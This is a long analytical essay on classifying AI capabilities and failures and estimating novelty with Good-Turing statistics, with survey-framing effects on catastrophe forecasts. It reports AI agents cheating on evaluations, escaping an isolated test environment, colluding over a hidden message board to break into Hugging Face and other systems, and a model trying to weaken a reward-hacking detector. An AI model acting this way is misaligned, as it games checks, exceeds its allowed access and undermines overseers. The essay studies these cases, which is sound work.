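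Performance is also uneven within a single named skill. As Jo and Wilson explain, theories of human testing usually treat a slip as random noise that averages out over many questions. But language models often give different answers when someone changes a question's wording or format, or adds a distracting detail, and these shifts are systematic. A benchmark normally has only one wording of each question, often in the style of the same few people, so the shifts may not average out even in a large benchmark.

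The evidence for shared causes is weaker. The language model BERT scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues found that three simple shortcuts could explain most of this success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. The model did worse on examples written so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Another model could get the same high score by tracking the meaning of the sentences, so the same score can have different causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise argues that such shortcuts don't explain performance that holds up when circumstances change.

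A single mechanism can also serve tasks with different names. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model added numbers and found a component that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same component was active when the model worked out the year of a journal article from its volume number. A benchmark designer would probably list the first task under arithmetic and the second under bibliography.

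How a model responds to an intervention depends on the surrounding software. Extra reasoning raised Astra's score a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, though scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. Training is a better test of whether a capability is a kind. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* proposes choosing new training data using groups of similar questions, which it calls capability slices. If a slice is a real kind, data that corrects some of its failures should also correct the others, and should have less effect on failures outside the slice.

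Researchers working independently have produced quite different lists of capabilities. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) has 14 domains in three layers, from perception and memory up to creativity and moral reasoning. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) has eight dimensions, including "Information Integration & Control", a heading not found among Maimon and colleagues' eight. ARC Prize divides the intelligence it tests into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. These lists serve different purposes, so the differences between them need not reflect disagreement about any model. But with each list, the regulator would count a different set of capabilities that only one model has shown, and would therefore get a different Good-Turing estimate.

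Maimon and colleagues used language models to name their factors, and the names were consistent across models. That is some evidence of agreement, but the outputs of models trained on much the same text are not very independent.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects tasks on which models performed at about chance level up to a certain size and much better beyond it. One would naturally record each jump as a new capability.

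A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right independently with probability p. If only a completely correct answer counts, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each part right | Average number of correct parts | Chance of a completely correct answer |
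|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100% |

Each row adds one correct part on average, but the first improvement raises the all-or-nothing score by half a percentage point and the last raises it by 65 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably get none completely right, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

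Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous score.

Part of the dispute is about how to classify performance. "Can do it" and "can't do it" form a coarse classification of something that may vary by degrees. This may be the right classification for a bank, which can't use a total with one wrong digit. But the regulator would do better to follow the average number of correct parts. In the table, that number rises steadily from 5 to 8 while the all-or-nothing score is still below 11%, so she could anticipate the capability. The Good-Turing estimate can't reflect this warning because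 it uses only the counts.

Using the coarse classification also requires choosing where to draw the line. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny threshold, success is practically impossible, and above a second threshold, δ, the model can solve the task reliably. The definition allows δ to be any number above zero and up to one. For a task with ten parts, a model passes a threshold of 0.5 once p, its probability of success on each part, reaches 0.933, and a threshold of 0.9 once p reaches 0.990.

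The number of attempts matters too. With p at 0.7, a single attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one success. If a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as a password that opens a file, it may be reasonable to say the model can already do the task.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In June 2026, METR reported three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, all from one set of test runs.

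The estimates differ because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
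| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Harding and Sharadin's account seems to imply that these attempts should be discarded, because a model that copies a hidden answer is not trying to solve the task in the relevant sense. But they also warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and that is what happened here. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

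Counting cheating as success combines two capabilities that a regulator would probably want to separate, writing software and finding weaknesses in a test. A model could become much better at finding weaknesses without getting better at writing software. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

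### Counting what a model has not yet shown

Statisticians have begun to apply estimates of unseen species directly to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) treats each item of knowledge, such as a theorem, as a species. It queries a model many times, counts how often each item appears, and estimates how many new items would appear with further queries.

The Good-Turing estimate concerns only the next observation. In 1956, Good and George Toulmin extended the reasoning to a further sample t times as large as the first. If n_r is the number of kinds seen exactly r times, the expected number of new kinds is about

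t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

In the ten observations used earlier, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are 2, 1 and 2. For the next ten observations, t is 1 and the formula gives 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 new kinds. If we merge the two singletons, the result is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. For the next thirty observations, the original counts give 6 − 9 + 54 = 51 new kinds, which is impossible because thirty observations can include at most thirty new kinds. The powers of t grow so fast that the formula becomes unreliable when t is above 1.

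*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* therefore uses a smoothed version, which gives less weight to the later terms. Its experiments use samples of 100,000 and set t at 100. The paper reports the share of a model's estimated knowledge that has already appeared. If 600 items have appeared and the method predicts 400 more, the share is 60%. The share falls as t increases, because more queries would bring out rarer items, so it is defined only for a stated amount of further questioning.

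The method also needs a same-kind relation for items of knowledge. "Pythagoras's theorem" and "the Pythagorean theorem" clearly name one item, but a program that compared only the wording would count two. It is less clear whether the versions of the central limit theorem are one theorem or many.

A list of theorems is easier to work with than a list of capabilities, because mathematicians have names for most theorems and largely agree on how to tell them apart. But a model that can name a theorem may not be able to prove or use it, so these estimates cover only what a model can recall.

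One model's answers to repeated queries under fixed settings are also close to exchangeable, since their order carries little information. The regulator's record of successive models is not exchangeable, because developers build each model on what they learned from the last and often train it specifically to do what earlier models could not. A capability that first appears in the latest model may appear in almost every later one. If the regulator treated it as a rare species she had seen once, she would greatly underestimate how often she will see it again.

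## Whether AI failures fall into kinds

The regulator will also want to know how likely the next AI failure is to be of a kind nobody has recorded. Researchers and companies have published dozens of lists of what goes wrong with AI, so she doesn't have to sort the past failures herself. But the lists use different criteria, so the same failure may be a new kind on one list and an already recorded kind on another.

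### Four published classifications

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines many of these lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched the literature for lists of AI risks and copied out the entries. The 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. To sort the entries, they revised two existing taxonomies until most of them fitted. The first sorts risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. The second sorts mainly by harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

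Each of the three questions about cause has three possible answers, one of which is "other", so every risk fits one of 27 combinations. Once all 27 have occurred, no risk can be new under this classification. The domains overlap, so they don't form a classification in the sense used so far. The entries are also risks that someone has described, not events that have happened. A Good-Turing estimate based on them would give the probability that the next author describes a new kind of risk, not the probability that the next failure is of a new kind. For example, only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

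The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harms and near misses, and several taxonomies classify the same incidents. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts them by harm and separates tangible from intangible harms. Another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies them by what the system was for, which technology it used, and which technical failure caused the incident. Annotators mark a cause as known or potential, since news reports often lack technical detail. An incident can therefore have a definite kind of harm but only a suspected kind of cause.

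Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) covers systems in which a model acts through software tools. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, developed it by interviewing practitioners and using an engineering method that lists the ways a system could fail and the effects of each. The taxonomy classifies failures mostly by mechanism. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse.

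Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of testing. Some of them are finer divisions of old ones. For instance, Microsoft added "goal hijacking", which means redirecting an agent without fully taking it over, because "agent compromise" had not distinguished this case well enough. But attacks through what an agent sees on a screen had no meaningful precedent in the first version, from 2025. Someone using the 2025 list would therefore have counted fewer than seven new kinds of failure.

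The fourth classification concerns teams of language-model agents that share a task. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts read 150 logs from five such systems without preset categories. This produced 14 kinds of failure, in three groups based on the part of the process that went wrong. In a later set of 1,642 logs, faults in the system's design made up 44.2% of failures, poor coordination between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of results 23.5%.

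The experts stopped when they found no new kinds of failure in further logs, in effect judging the novelty probability to be close to zero for their classification and those systems. Other systems have since produced failures that don't fit the classification well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled on a midpoint while trying to reach consensus, and no single category fits this well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Neither its classification nor the earlier one is finer than the other, because several of its failures have no counterpart among the 14 kinds, and three of the 14, including the loss of a shared conversation history, can't occur in its systems.

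### What a kappa score measures

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between annotators using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. In each of three rounds, three annotators separately labelled five logs, discussed their disagreements and then changed the definitions, adding, merging or removing categories where necessary. After the three rounds, kappa averaged 0.88. It was 0.79, without further changes, on two systems that had not been used to develop the categories.

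The second figure is more informative because it shows that the definitions also work on unfamiliar systems. The first shows that people who had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements had learned to apply the definitions in the same way. Neither figure shows how well a newcomer would apply them.

Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI model, to label most of the logs. Its labels matched the experts' 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.58. These two numbers imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, which is high because most failures are absent from most logs. After o1 received worked examples, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.77, but it still missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked.

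An average kappa can also hide disagreement about the rare failures that a novelty probability depends on. The rarest of the 14 kinds made up 0.8% of the failures in the larger collection, so it may not have appeared in the 15 logs used to settle the definitions.

A high kappa doesn't show that the categories support predictions. Two jewellers who know when each stone in a tray was first examined could sort the stones into grue and not grue with a kappa of 1. A low kappa is more informative, because we can't count kinds reliably if experts disagree about which is which. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had confirmed the facts they gave one another, and their kappa was about 0.4. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same final response, correct answer and definitions.

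### Nine cases of unauthorised access

In 2026 several companies admitted that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists nine organisations that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached. The timeline also includes failed attempts and visits to public pages, which the count below leaves out. The agents' aims are inferred from their assigned tasks or, for Hugging Face, from their reasoning text.

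| Company and target | Immediate cause | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, an AI company | Agents got out of an isolated test environment | Learn how the test was scored |
| OpenAI: an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Faulty test set-up | Complete a hacking exercise |
| Meta: one company | Faulty test set-up | Complete a hacking exercise |
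| Google: three companies | Guessed password (one), exposed passwords (two) | Complete a hacking exercise |

In all nine cases, the outcome was that an agent entered an outside system. The Good-Turing estimates below treat "not reported" as a separate kind.

| How we sort the nine cases | Counts | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By outcome | 9 | 0 |
| By immediate cause | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 0.22 |
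| By immediate cause, with guessed and exposed passwords separate | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| By apparent aim | 7, 1, 1 | 0.22 |

These figures illustrate the method but cannot support a forecast, because with only nine cases each singleton adds 0.11 to the estimate. If the Medicare case turned out to have the same cause and aim as the Hugging Face case, the second and fourth estimates would both fall from 0.22 to zero.

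The causes are not quite comparable either, because some reports explain how the agent reached the internet and others how it entered the target. Meta blamed a misconfigured test, which explains how its model got online. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, reports that the same model exploited a third party's security flaw, which explains how it entered the target, so we could list the case under either cause.

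It is also unclear what counts as one observation. The four Anthropic and Meta cases seem to have been caused by a single problem with the test environment, so they may not be separate observations. If we counted them as one, there would be six observations with three singletons, and the estimate by cause would be 0.5. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that four more services were accessed in the Hugging Face incident. If we instead counted each of these services separately under the same cause, there would be 13 observations with one singleton, and the estimate would be 0.08.

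The companies also chose what to disclose and when. Google confirmed its three cases only after a newspaper asked. Anthropic found its three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have had less to report. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by November but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list drawn mostly from public reports, warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

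Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four cases that OpenAI disclosed later, in October. In one of them, a model had made a purchase from a cryptocurrency wallet without the owner's consent. If we regard spending someone's money as a different outcome from entering a system, this was a new kind of outcome, and the estimate of zero that came from sorting by outcome was too low.

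### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

In these tables, the Hugging Face case is the only one with its cause and the only one with its aim, but some evidence suggests that it belongs to an older kind, *reward hacking*, which means pursuing the score instead of the task. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

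In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that an agent passes by exploiting a piece of software and retrieving a hidden string of data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls attempts to cheat on these exercises a primary driver of the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. The company also found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. On this reading, reward hacking had simply grown with the models' abilities.

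METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the best evidence for the other reading. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI's version did not check this. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

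Some agents also gave up their own chance of a good score by ending their runs on purpose so that the others could learn how the scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An agent that pursues only its own score has no reason to do this. The usual reward hack of early 2026, in which a single agent altered a test or opened an answer file, also offers little precedent for it.

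Even so, one can describe much of the change as a matter of degree. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the incident far more severe than any misbehaviour made public before it, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as a jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Such a jump becomes a new kind only once someone sets a threshold, as we saw with the scores of emergent abilities.

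The agents' aims varied, so sorting by aim doesn't settle how to classify the case. Greenblatt reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining, but that some agents wanted the solution to a particular exercise and others wanted shared credentials or computing resources. Hugging Face's investigators, working from the agents' actions on its systems, thought the agents wanted solutions. That evidence makes the case look much more like ordinary cheating.

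OpenAI's account of the causes suggests an answer between the two readings. OpenAI names four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. It believes the communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams, which would give it a different origin from the cheating. If that is right, the break-in was a new combination of failures that had already occurred separately, like the black squirrel, which combined a familiar species with a familiar colour. The break-in would be new under a classification that records both cheating and collusion, but not under one that records only whether an agent cheated.

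Whether an event counts as new also depends on whose record we use. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during OpenAI's training runs since May, and one team had noticed some of this activity by the end of that month. So the collusion was new to the public in July, but not to everyone at OpenAI.

### Emergent misalignment

Failures that look unrelated may still have a common cause. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't tell them about the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, for example by praising the idea of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure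 code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the context as well.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later looked for the mechanism by comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training. They found a recurring pattern of activity, called a feature, that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

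In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues derived a similar pattern from one misaligned model and used it to reduce misalignment in other models trained on different harmful data. Several failures therefore responded to the same intervention, which is the test we applied to diseases. Suppose bad medical advice, risky financial advice and hostile remarks each appeared once in a record of ten failures. They would add 0.3 to the Good-Turing estimate if we counted them as three kinds, and nothing if we counted them as one.

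Reward hacking can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. In 12% of runs of one test, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Whether sabotage accompanies cheating can therefore depend on the training method, which is a reason not to merge them into one kind.

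The effect also varies greatly between models. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine open models and found misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before the training. Asking for answers in a structured data format instead of ordinary prose roughly doubled the rate. So the mechanism is real in some models, but we can't assume it links the failures of every model. None of these experiments shows that it caused the break-ins of 2026.

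### Categories for reporting and liability

Many categories of AI failure were never meant to group failures by mechanism. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news about AI as an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The monitor labels OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) an incident because users lost data. It labels OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) a hazard because nobody had yet been harmed. If a backup had saved the users' data in the first case, the mechanism would have been the same, but the harm would not have occurred.

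Lawyers classify cases in yet another way. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The company's conduct matters much more here than the agents' reasons for wanting to understand a scorer. A case in which a company ignored warnings about a faulty data centre could belong to the same legal category.

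Such categories need not be arbitrary, because a classification can be the right one for a particular decision, as the clinic's treatment groups were. A regulator who requires companies to notify users of lost data can enforce the rule once she knows that data were lost, even if nobody has explained why the model deleted them. Microsoft offers its categories to designers, who can check whether each kind of failure could occur in their system and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. Cemri and colleagues describe a team of agents in which one ended conversations without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. They classed this as disobeying a role, changed the workflow so that the chief executive had the final say, and report a 9.4% increase in the team's success rate.

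These uses require categories that people can apply consistently and that sometimes point to a remedy. To forecast new kinds of failure, the categories must also capture whatever makes past failures informative about future ones. Both of the OECD's labels have already occurred many times, so a Good-Turing estimate based on them would be zero whatever happened next. A ministry could still use the labels to decide which reports to investigate first.

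## Catastrophes and the probabilities people give them

The regulator had nine break-ins to sort, but if she asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, she has no agreed past cases. People also define a catastrophe by how much harm it does, which puts events with very different causes into one category.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts, surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about AI events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These events have different causes and call for different precautions, so as a group they fail two of the tests we applied to diseases. A threshold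 can also separate events with the same cause. For example, a software fault that kills 51 hospital patients would not have counted if it had killed 49.

No larger catastrophes have been recorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) considered scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such risks.

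A rule of succession can still produce a number from an empty record, but the number comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption. Suppose the regulator counts 14 years of modern AI without a catastrophe and wants the probability of at least one in the next ten years. Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary years, one with a catastrophe and one without. If she adds one catastrophic year and b safe ones, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next m years, after N safe years, is

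m/(N + b + m).

| Imaginary safe years (b) | Before any observations | After 14 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 40% |
| 99 | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| 999 | 0.99% | 0.98% |

Fourteen safe years are strong evidence against the first starting point but hardly affect the other two. She needs something besides the record to choose between 8% and 1%. People often turn to a list of possible scenarios, and psychologists have studied how such lists affect their estimates.

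### Experiments with lists of outcomes

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people trees for a car that fails to start and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. One group saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems", to which they gave 7.8% on average. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39% in total. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the second group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also made too little allowance for the missing branches.

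A new kind of failure would fall under "All other problems", which is like De Morgan's extra slot. The experiment suggests that people who estimate the chance of something new from a list will tend to underestimate it. *Fault Trees* also reports that people gave a branch more importance when they saw it split into two.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found the same effect without a diagram. In *Support Theory* (1994), they report asking Stanford students about the causes of deaths in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler called this *unpacking*. They argued that naming the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes those possibilities more vivid.

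Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offer another explanation, based on the number of items on the list. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the listed outcomes are equally likely. For an event that covers k of the n outcomes on a list, we can write this as

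judged probability = (1 − w)s + w·k/n.

Here s is the probability that the person's evidence supports, and w is the weight she gives to equal shares.

Suppose an analyst's evidence supports a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and she gives a weight w of 0.3 to an even split among the listed outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she gives catastrophe 3.5% + 15%, or 18.5%. If it has three kinds of catastrophe and "no catastrophe", her probabilities for the three add up to 3.5% + 22.5%, or 26%. If it has one catastrophe and four happier futures, she gives the catastrophe 3.5% + 6%, or 9.5%.

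Analysts can use such a model to correct the bias. The first two answers differ by 7.5 percentage points, and the equal shares used in them, 1/2 and 3/4, differ by 25, so w must be 0.3. Subtracting the 15 points that the equal share adds to the first answer and dividing by 0.7 gives 5% again. This works only if w and s stay the same from one question to the next. If Tversky and Koehler are right that naming an outcome makes people think of new reasons for it, s changes.

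The wording of a question can suggest how to divide up the possibilities, even if it doesn't list them. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), and the second suggests seven, one for each day. People gave higher probabilities when asked the first question. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes later studies that let people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. Their ranges still depended on how many events the question listed, even though they could have expressed ignorance by giving a wide range.

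### Wording in AI surveys

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses two descriptions of very advanced AI. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

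An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation in this sense therefore can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, and it must be at least as probable by any given date. Survey respondents nevertheless expected full automation to come later.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
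|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The second comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey covers 1,580 researchers, about 10% of those invited. The team that ran it doesn't know why the gap is so large, but they think the definitions and wording may contribute. Unpacking may contribute too, because the questions about occupations first ask about several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

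The format of a question affects the answers even when the event stays the same. Some respondents give the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and others give the year by which it reaches certain probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, notes that the two formats are logically equivalent but drew different answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey kept each respondent to one format throughout to reduce confusion. The published dates also depend on choices analysts make afterwards. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

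In 2023 the survey also included several versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to the general version was 5%. The median was 10% for a version limited to humans failing to control AI systems, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent.

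In the latest survey, the effect of wording seems smaller. Portfolio gives an average of 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for the three wordings combined. One of the other two wordings could still have drawn higher answers and the other lower ones, with the differences offsetting each other in the combined average. The median for the general question had risen to 10%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers put an adapted version of the same question to an audience at Harvard. The audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The paper's possible reasons for this result include the use of ranges, an added mention of "unimpeded" development, and the fact that the audience had chosen to come. We can't tell how much each contributed.

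The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it asked members of the public about human extinction. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. The example probabilities shown in the odds version may also have influenced their answers. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected experts to be less affected.

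Readers can also mistake what a percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched events. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can be far apart. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% to the institute's question while putting the probability of rapid progress at zero.

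The same percentage can refer to different events, as it does in four estimates of 10%. Two come from the surveys above. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a third, from a study in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who called the fourth not unreasonable.

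| Reported by | Event given a probability of 10% | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No deadline |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years in an AI-related catastrophe, if AI progresses rapidly | By 2100 |
| NDTV | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Next five years |
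| International Business Times | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |

A reader who accepted both the first and the last row would have to assign the whole 10% to extinction within a decade. That would leave a probability of zero for later extinction and for disempowerment that people survive. The black-and-white panda got its probability of zero in the same way, from two estimates that each seemed reasonable alone.

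### Survival stories

Some philosophers work from the opposite list, of ways in which humanity could survive. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and each can fail in two ways:

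- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

We can think of these as four safeguards. If each fails half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Listing a fifth such safeguard lowers the chance to 3.1%, and listing ten in total lowers it to 0.1%. Someone who considered only the two premises would get 25%.

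The fifth safeguard might come from dividing an existing one in two. Suppose we split the last safeguard, detection, into detection by companies and detection by governments, and again assume that each fails half the time. Detection as a whole now fails only a quarter of the time, although we have learned nothing about it. To keep its failure rate at one half, a coherent judge would have to give each part a failure rate of about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The chance that everything fails would then remain at 6.25%.

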